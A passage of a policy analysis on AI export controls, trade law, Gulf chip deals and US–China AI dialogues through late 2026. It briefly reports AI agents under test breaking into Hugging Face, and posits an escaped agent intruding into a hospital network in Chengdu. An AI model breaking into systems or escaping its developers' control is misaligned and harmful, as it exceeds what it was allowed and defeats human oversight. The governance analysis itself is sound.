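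Dependent states might want a treaty to protect them from that power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access, pool their capacity regionally and keep open-weight models as a hedge. A guarantee of access would limit the United States' discretion, but not how powerful its models could become.

### Copying, publication and remote use

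Export law developed around goods, and it controls information mainly through its connection to them. According to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, software is controlled if a list names it or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology is controlled if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance level at which that item is controlled. A model trained on sonar recordings to guide a torpedo could meet these tests. A general-purpose model that can write code for cyberattacks may be more dangerous, but it probably does not meet them.

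If governments list general models directly, as BIS did with 4E091, they need a measure to decide which models to cover. The number of training operations measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do, so an older model may need a licence while a smaller and better one does not. The executive order uses capability tests instead. These measure the danger more closely, but scores can change with the tools around a model, and exporters cannot use a secret threshold to check whether they are obeying the law. SIPRI warns that controls on all widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

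Control lists generally exempt software and information in the public domain, as do American regulations. The exemption protects science and free speech, and it spares governments from trying to license something that anyone can already copy. It also means that export law is least likely to cover the most complete transfer of a model, which is publishing its weights for everyone. As written, 4E091 might have let a company publish its weights worldwide even if it could not get a licence to send them to one customer in India.

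Even where the law clearly applies, officials would struggle to detect a breach, because customs officers cannot inspect a weights file sent as ordinary encrypted traffic the way they can open a crate of chips. SIPRI notes that enforcement against such transfers has to rely on special investigations, such as audits with digital forensics. Some researchers may not know that they are exporters.

Most states also control exports of unlisted items bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or for armed forces under a UN arms embargo. These controls could cover weights without a new list entry, but only if the exporter or the authorities know the end use. Governments have not agreed which other military uses of AI should lead them to refuse an export. SIPRI suggests that they name some of these uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, and add specific AI technologies to the Wassenaar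 or EU lists.

### Chinese licences and Chinese downloads

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies covers know-how directly, which makes it broader than a list of goods. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology that recommends content to individual users to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed a licence to include its algorithm in a sale. The Chinese government can therefore amend the catalogue to require export licences for AI software.

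Chinese companies give away weights that American companies would keep private. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American assessment of its cyber skills. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the best closed models did about 20 times.

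The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' maximum capabilities, not what customers would get. Still, the US government had just suspended two models because foreigners might misuse their hacking capabilities, and a Chinese company was now offering a model with a weaker version of those capabilities for download. The US can do little under its export law to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

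The releases suit China. RUSI mentions that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. A government can therefore regard weights as strategically important and still want foreigners to have them, because their use abroad brings influence. Beijing also gives up no legal power by tolerating the releases, since it could later amend the catalogue to cover weights. Foreign users would then keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

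### Whether this amounts to a sovereign claim

In parts of the American record, the government appears to claim that it alone decides who may use a frontier model. Lutnick reserved the power to change the list of approved users at any time. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his testimony that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the voluntary scheme. After June, a developer that declines to show its model to the government risks a letter like Anthropic's.

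The United States no longer has a standing category for weights, and it never used the one it had for 22 months. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The June directive dealt more with access than with weights, and it ended after negotiations with the company. Governments have also left weights out of the binding AI treaty and the UN resolutions, so a state can cite neither an exclusion for weights nor an affirmed national right over them. Of the six treatments, weights therefore still fall under "silence". The American government has asserted power over particular models when it saw a danger, which is a weaker and less predictable claim than the one it makes over advanced chips.

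The June directive shows that the American government is willing to cut off allied users of a commercial model overnight, and that a company will comply before any court has ruled on the legal theory. A single case cannot show how often this will happen, or whether a company on better terms with the Pentagon would have received the same letter. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 adds a little evidence, because officials obtained a say over the first users of two companies' models in the same month, through the directive in one case and a request to OpenAI in the other.

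Of the two American controls, only Category 4E091 separated partners from adversaries, as one would expect if fear of China drove the policy. The June letter treated a Canadian bank and a Chinese ministry alike, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. For those two weeks, the policy distinguished between Americans and foreigners. Haste may explain this, since officials had no list of trusted foreign users ready and dropped the distinction entirely on 30 June.

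## What trade and technology deals show

The United States and China already have binding obligations to each other on chip exports because both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers all traded goods, including chips, and its Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licences. American chip controls therefore breach the agreement unless an exception applies, most obviously the security exception in Article XXI.

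### How the security exception works

Article XXI(b) allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods meant directly or indirectly for armed forces, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments disagree about how much the words "which it considers" cover. On the widest reading, a member decides for itself both whether a measure is necessary and whether an emergency exists, so the exception is entirely self-judging. On a narrower reading, the member judges necessity, but a panel of trade adjudicators checks whether the measure falls within one of the exception's categories.

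A WTO panel first had to choose between these readings in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods. The panel chose the narrower reading. It reasoned that the categories exist to limit a member's discretion, and could not do so if the member also decided whether they applied. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise defence or public order concerns.

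Members have much more freedom to decide whether a measure is necessary. The measure need only be a plausible way to protect the security interest that the member names (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). Russia met both tests and won the dispute.

If a panel applied this reasoning to chips, the United States would probably have its strongest case under the category for military supplies. BIS justified its 2022 controls by citing China's military modernisation, and the words "directly or indirectly" could cover chips sold to a civilian cloud company that serves the army. But the 2019 panel also looked for a close and genuine link between the measure and its aim. That link is harder to show now that American officials want to slow China's AI development in general. A limit on chips rented to a Chinese drug company, for example,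 has little to do with supplying an army.

### Washington's reading

In December 2022 WTO panels ruled on the 25% steel and 10% aluminium tariffs that President Trump had imposed in his first term. In the case China brought, the panel found that the duties broke American tariff commitments and that the United States had not imposed them in time of war or a comparable emergency (WTO, 2022).

The United States appealed, which stopped the rulings from taking effect. It had blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so an appeal would send the case into what *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* (Farge and Blenkinsop, 2022) calls a legal void. WTO members never adopted the report on China's complaint (Kobayashi, 2024, *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*).

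In *Statements by the United States* (2023), the US Trade Representative said that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO ...", a position it claims to have held for over 70 years. It argues that a trade body has no competence in such matters, and that the panels' approach would make governments wait until the damage was done. The second argument has some force for AI, since a state that restricts chips to slow a rival's weapons programme wants to act years before any conflict. But the US position would protect steel tariffs as well as chip controls, and a WTO panel had already objected in 2019 that it would make a member's trade obligations depend on that member's will alone.

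The United States took the same position against Norway, so rivalry with China cannot explain it. In that steel case, USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) invoked "the sovereign right of a state" to protect its essential security as it considers necessary, and argued that WTO members never gave up this right. The first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations have all defended the claim. This consistency is the best evidence so far that a legal classification can persist regardless of the other party, though the claim concerns security in general and predates any concern about AI chips.

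In March 2026 the United States proposed, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), that WTO members adopt its view of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property as an authoritative interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether a measure was necessary and whether the required circumstances existed, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. Under the six treatments, this would turn a security exception into something close to an affirmed national right. For AI, the interpretation would cover chip shipments and probably rented compute, which trade law treats as a service.

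An earlier version of the proposal, from December 2024, let harmed states seek a remedy through a "non-violation" claim, arguing that a measure, even if lawful, had taken away trade benefits they had reason to expect. A successful claim leads to some rebalancing of concessions, but the other state can keep its measure. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy, which the quoted part of its own proposal does not mention. An AI agreement could similarly let each party be the sole judge of its security but require it to compensate the others whenever it used the exception.

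### China's complaint about chip controls

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, two months after BIS introduced them. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the complaint, DS615, relies on agreements covering goods, investment, intellectual property and services. China began by requesting consultations, which members must hold before one of them can ask for a panel. In January 2026 USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel.

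China has never taken its argument to a WTO panel, and it may have good reasons to wait. The United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, as it did with the steel reports. A victory could also hurt China, because its rare-earth licences also restrict exports and would need the same exception. The two governments accuse each other of abusing the national security exception, but both benefit because nobody can enforce its limits against them.

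### Source code, algorithms and weights

Some trade agreements limit what a government may demand to see inside software. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars a member country from requiring another member's companies to give access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. The ban also covers any "algorithm expressed in that source code". USMCA's *Digital Trade* (2023) still allows a regulator or court to demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided that the regulator or court protects the code from disclosure.

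The agreement's wording does not fit model weights well. Programmers write source code, whereas training produces the weights, which developers usually store in a separate file. Under the agreement, an algorithm is "a defined sequence of steps" and is protected only where source code expresses it. A language model's code sets out steps of multiplication and addition, and the weights supply most of the numbers used in those steps.

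If Canada required every AI developer to deposit its weights with a regulator before selling a model there, an American developer could object that the code and the weights form one piece of software, and that the requirement defeats the purpose of Article 19.16. Canada could reply that it had asked for neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in source code, a reading closer to the article's text.

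The technology industry seems unsure that the present text protects weights. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked USTR for a new USMCA annex under which the three governments would not require companies to disclose weights in order to market an AI application. The request does not prove a gap, because lobbyists sometimes ask for a promise they think they already have. The annex would also discourage "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of compute that disadvantage particular suppliers. If Canada copied the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, American companies could then challenge it as arbitrary.

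Opponents think the existing clause goes too far. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, objects that it contains no general exception for routine oversight. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) adds that a regulator may need the code to find out whether it has grounds to investigate. ICPA's unofficial *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review, but ICPA found no comprehensive American or Mexican digital trade proposal in published government text.

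Article 19.12 of the same chapter is a rare binding rule on compute. It forbids each party from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there. In this agreement among close trading partners, the United States, Mexico and Canada each gave up some control over where commercial computing takes place. The chapter excludes government procurement and government-held information. According to ICPA, Canada has raised the idea of a sovereign cloud for government data that would use the procurement exclusion. USMCA also has a general security exception, which is self-judging and, unlike Article XXI, has no list of permitted circumstances.

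### Chips for the Gulf

The US deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia set conditions on particular data centres. Both states want to become AI hubs and can pay for the chips, but need US export licences to get them. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) compares four deals and finds that they divide ownership and control quite differently.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which the Emirati government effectively controls. G42 had worked with the Chinese company Huawei, so the US government wanted assurances. The resulting Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42, though both governments contributed to the negotiations. It commits the companies to US export control law, stronger security and safeguards against diversion. According to Microsoft, G42 must also check its customers' identities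 to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee reviews compliance, and the agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

A much larger plan followed in May 2025. G42 would build and own a data centre campus called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies would run most of the AI systems in it. Under a preliminary agreement between the two governments, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If all 500,000 were B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, their processing performance would equal that of about 1.1 million H100s. G42's share would be about 300 times the threshold in the remote-access rule.

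Chavez expected the licences to forbid Chinese technology and personnel, require usage logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection. As of October 2025 the two governments had not settled the details. The next month the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. This was far below the volumes in the preliminary agreement.

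Amazon's cloud company, AWS, will run a cluster of AI servers in Saudi Arabia as part of a joint investment with HUMAIN of more than $5 billion. HUMAIN will own and operate other data centres itself, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Saudi officials describe those chips as a sovereign asset for training national models, although Chavez expects their licences to carry the same conditions as the UAE's.

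### Conditions that come with supply

The Gulf deals suggest that states will accept binding conditions on compute in bilateral agreements that also supply them with chips. Both governments speak of AI as a matter of sovereignty, yet both appear willing to let a foreign power restrict who uses their data centres. If the inspection terms are as reported, American officials could inspect an Emirati company's chips in the UAE.

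The Gulf states, however, were negotiating over chips they did not yet have. A Gulf state that rejects the terms gets no American chips, whereas the United States or China could reject a treaty limit and keep the compute it already has. Like export controls in general, the known conditions bind only the recipient, and none guarantees that the United States will keep supplying chips. The United States enforces the conditions partly through the threat of refusing the next licence, which weakens if the recipient has enough chips or finds another supplier.

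The Microsoft–G42 contract and US export licences are also binding in a more limited sense than a treaty, because neither creates duties between the United States and the UAE. The US–UAE framework could contain such duties, but its detailed security terms were still unsettled when Chavez wrote.

Neither the Microsoft–G42 agreement nor any licence for Stargate UAE was public in October 2025, and the expected licence terms come from reporting about negotiations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the UAE obtained something in return, such as notice before a suspension or limits on what inspectors may see. Such a clause would make the deal a better model for a treaty between equals. Without one, the deal is closer to an export control that the customer has agreed to.

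### Looser promises and stricter ones

Washington has also offered partners less precise terms. Pax Silica is an American-led declaration among countries that supply different parts of the AI industry, from minerals to chips and models. According to *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026), its signatories pledge to coordinate on investment security, infrastructure and enforcement, and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the AI supply chain. Because they promise only an effort, a signatory could refuse a particular sale without breaking the pledge. The declaration does not allocate chips or limit anyone's compute.

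The American AI Exports Program is more commercial. Consortia of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Approved packages can receive diplomatic support and possibly public finance. The Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Buyers would decide how to configure and use the systems. But Chavez observes that the White House has not offered them uninterrupted access to the most advanced American technology, or a right to switch suppliers if US policy changes. It has also left open whether buyers may combine American chips with Chinese models.

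Trade agreements can go further and bind a partner to US export policy. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia undertook to align with US export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining them. Unlike the Gulf contracts and licences, this is a duty between states, and it would allow Washington to change Malaysia's obligations by changing its own rules. But Malaysia signed under the threat of tariffs, and signature alone does not bring such an agreement into force. Despite the agreement, a year later BIS included Malaysia among the five countries that need licences because of diversion risks. Kilcrease and Gertz (2025), in *Public Comments on Economic Security and USMCA*, propose adding economic security commitments to the agreement with Canada and Mexico.

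| Arrangement | Who owns the facilities or chips | Who runs or uses them | Security conditions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 | G42 owns the data centres | Microsoft runs the cloud | Exclusion of Chinese entities, joint compliance committee | Contract and US export licence |
| Stargate UAE | G42 owns the campus | American companies are to run most AI systems | Expected bans on Chinese technology and staff, logs, US inspection | Government framework and export licences, with details unsettled in October 2025 |
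| AWS–HUMAIN | Not disclosed | AWS runs the cloud, HUMAIN builds models | No published agreement on security | Contract and US export law |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Same expected licence terms as for the UAE | Contract and US export licence |
| AI Exports Program | Depends on the package | The buyer configures and uses the systems | Depends on the package and export licences | Contract and US export law |
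| Pax Silica | No transfer of chips | "Trusted partners" may gain access | Coordination on investment and enforcement | Political declaration |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | No transfer of chips | Not specified | Alignment with US export controls | Written as a binding agreement, signed in 2025 |

### How dependent states respond

Governments that rely on American technology have begun to build alternatives. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024. By January 2026 he counted nearly 130 in more than 50 countries, for an index that CNAS, a Washington think tank, planned to publish. The governments' aims include keeping data under domestic law, avoiding dependence on one supplier and supporting national languages. In June 2026, the US directive to Anthropic cut off even allied users, a strong example of the loss of access that some of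 them worried about.

These projects seldom aim at complete independence. India's programme subsidises compute from several providers, decides who receives it, funds models in Indian languages and maintains a national collection of data, but American chips and software remain central to it. The Indian government is increasing its control over allocation while accepting foreign control over the supply of chips, which it cannot yet replace.

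A state may also remain exposed to American law even if its data centres are locally owned. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, wherever the data is stored. If AWS runs a Saudi data centre, Saudi ownership of the building does not remove this risk. CNAS recommends confidential computing, which hides data even from the cloud provider while the machine processes it. This protects the data but does not stop a government from ordering the provider to suspend its service.

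A state that keeps its compute at home to retain control over it may have to accept a higher risk of losing it in a war. CNAS describes Iranian strikes that disabled two of AWS's three regional data centres in the UAE and disrupted banks and other businesses. Emirati rules requiring companies to keep data in the country had limited their use of backups abroad.

Open-weight models are a cheaper hedge, but many of the strongest come from China. CNAS has since reported that Beijing announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from its support for open weights.

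The EU presented a technological sovereignty package in 2026. An older instrument, the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework for procurement, links sovereignty to minimising dependence on technology from outside the EU. Chavez accepts that some such requirements address real security concerns but thinks others are disguised trade barriers. The panels in the steel cases faced a similar problem, which is hard to solve if each government is the only judge of its own security.

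In a blueprint from Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and their colleagues propose that middle powers develop advanced AI together. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 count, about 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies own part of that, so even a broad coalition would start far behind. Its members would also have to agree how much compute each contributes, who may use it and who holds the resulting weights. If they put those rules in a treaty, they would accept from one another the kind of binding limits that the Gulf states accept from a supplier.

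Such a project would still need to buy chips, most of them American designs that require US licences. Washington could attach conditions to the sale, as it did with G42. The coalition would have more bargaining power than the UAE if it included the Netherlands and Japan, because both make machines the chip industry needs and could ask for guarantees of chip supply in return.

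## What the United States and China have been willing to discuss

The United States and China together hold about four-fifths of the world's compute, so a binding limit on it would have little effect unless both joined. Their presidents have discussed AI since 2023. The two governments publish only short summaries of these talks, and most other details come from American officials speaking to reporters.

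### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first session took place in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done.

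Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about AI systems escaping human control as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls.

The attendees spoke anonymously two years after the event, and officials who wanted an agreement have a reason to blame the other side for the lack of one. Their claim that China raised export controls is credible, because the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary in May 2024 recorded a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Their claim that the Chinese delegates had little concern about runaway AI is harder to trust, because a government short of chips might complain about chips first even if it had other worries.

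Former American officials disagree about how interested China was in the most advanced AI and how aware it was of the risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials found talk of losing control "a bit abstract" because China concentrates on applying AI across its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested or unaware. He pointed out that leaders of top Chinese laboratories openly complain about their lack of compute.

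In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much wider commitment. Under the narrower wording, an AI system could still sort radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The statement created no legal duty or inspections, and both sides probably gave up little, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine make that decision. Sullivan nevertheless called it "a breaking of the seal". He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

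### Beijing, May 2026

American interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly before President Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about an emergency channel but had not decided what form it would take. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

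After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments, but he described its purpose as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report of his answer by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

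Bessent's protocol comes closer to covering model weights than anything else in these talks. A criminal group can obtain a model by stealing its weights or by downloading weights that a developer has published. Both governments would gain from an agreement against theft, but one that also covered downloads would mainly restrict China, whose companies publish weights of a kind that American companies usually keep private. Bessent later said, in a November interview reported in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that the foreign models then multiplying were "predominantly Chinese" and that AI-based attacks came from them.

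### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi's state visit. Afterwards he said he hoped for a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, an article in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. Runaway agents were a practical concern by then because, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

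He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead their countries' trade talks, and they put the AI dialogue under the same arrangement. China's Commerce Ministry announced that they had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Combining the two sets of talks makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or minerals. It also makes military AI an awkward subject, because neither man is responsible for armed forces.

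Both governments published the results of the state visit on 26 September, Beijing time. The American entries below are from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese entries are from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
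| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning system | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The texts match closely except on the name. According to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said when asked about the name that China respected the American term and that the parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. The ministry was politely indicating that China had not adopted the term.

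The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so this difference is harmless in a summary. If a treaty used the term, a government could later argue that it covers only machines more capable than people, which would exempt every drone and targeting program now in service.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

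Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's laboratory and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. An American official could tell Beijing that this was an accident and list the internet addresses the agent was using, so that Chinese technicians could block them. The warning could prevent a crisis without revealing model weights or chip counts. Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, a danger that a Tsinghua University scholar raises in AI Safety in China. If they did not believe the explanation, they might ask for the agent's logs. The company might refuse, since logs can show how a model works and what it can do.

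### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the planned agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which draws on his prepared remarks.

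Testing methods are easier to share than models. An American institute could describe a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network, and a Chinese laboratory could run it on its own model without disclosing the weights or even the score. Some tests, such as those that check whether a model will help with biological weapons, are harder to share because they contain some of the knowledge that their designers want to keep from spreading.

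*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the United States and China confirmed 27 November as the date for the next session of their AI dialogue. Their teams were still working out the agenda, participants and topics, and the date alone does not show what either side accepted in the talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and he put it in three ways that differ in scope. Reuters' account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains all three:

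- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a program that picks one truck in a convoy as a target. The third might require only that a general approve the offensive, after which machines could choose every target, so armed forces could follow it without changing much.

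No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of armed forces. The accounts agree on human control in general, but the military part comes from Bessent, who was presenting it as a major achievement of the president's trip. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

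Both armed forces also have plans that work against keeping people involved in military decisions. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before an opponent does. He argued that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation would still be "involved" under any of Bessent's three versions.

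### What stayed off the table

| Meeting | Main subject | Chips | Model weights | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Risks of advanced AI | China complained about US export controls | Absent from attendees' accounts | Absent from attendees' accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Outside the statement | Outside the statement | Nuclear decisions only |
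| Beijing, May 2026 | Opening a dialogue | Outside the announced results | Touched by Bessent's protocol on non-state actors | Outside the announced results |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Outside the AI results | Outside the AI results | Outside the AI results |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI | Bessent restated the US limit on sales | Absent from Bessent's account | Oral understanding, according to Bessent |

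China raised chips as a grievance in Geneva, and the United States has since set its chip policy unilaterally. It announced the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". China has less reason to press its complaint than it had in 2024. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. The accounts of these meetings describe disputes over what the United States will sell, but no offer by either government to limit its own compute.

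The United States had its own reasons to raise the copying of models. In April 2026, a White House office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September agenda, but the AI results that the two governments announced include nothing on it. It is unclear which side dropped the subject, or whether they discussed it privately. After the summit, Trump said he did not want to "integrate" American AI development with China's, according to Lianhe Zaobao. That comes close to ruling out an agreement on model weights, though he may have meant joint projects more broadly.

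### Why each side guards its position

American officials say openly that they want to keep their lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, and he described stronger American models as the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones. But he said that human control over major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He separates rules on use, which he considers negotiable, from anything that would slow American laboratories.

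Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After the summit, he also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He seems to object less to an agreement with one rival than to rules from a world body, which is a problem for the idea that rivalry alone decides what a state will discuss. But he may only have meant that each country would regulate its own companies.

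Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He is describing other people's motives and worked for the government that made the proposals, but Chinese commentary gives his claim some support. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing ground and predicted tighter controls on Chinese AI. The remote-access rule two months later is unlikely to have changed their view.

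Both sides have reason to be suspicious of a limit on compute, because the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, on Epoch AI's October count. A freeze at present levels would make that advantage permanent, while an equal cap at China's level would require the United States to leave about six-sevenths of its compute idle. The Los Angeles Times reports a related American worry that Beijing will plead weakness to win extra concessions. Many in Washington believe in hindsight that the terms of China's entry into the WTO, and a cybersecurity deal under President Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage.

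China's official position favours a wider forum. Asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue reflected American thinking, Guo said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance, with bilateral talks alongside it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. China has long advocated broad multilateral rules, but the two governments set up the narrow talks on safety and warnings that the United States wanted.

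Some Chinese scholars prefer the narrow approach on its merits. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Tsinghua scholar cited in *AI Safety in China* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on safety testing, exercises on AI risks, talks on terminology, and a channel for incidents. None of these would require laboratories to show each other model weights or governments to count chips.

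### A first step, or what was left

Supporters of the dialogue can point to some growth. The presidents addressed nuclear weapons in 2024 and, if Bessent's account is right, military AI in general in 2026. The talks began as a single session in Geneva and now have named leaders and a planned warning channel. Officials who exchange warnings may also learn whom to call and which reports to believe. They would need that experience to run a stricter agreement. Bessent said in his speech that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced.

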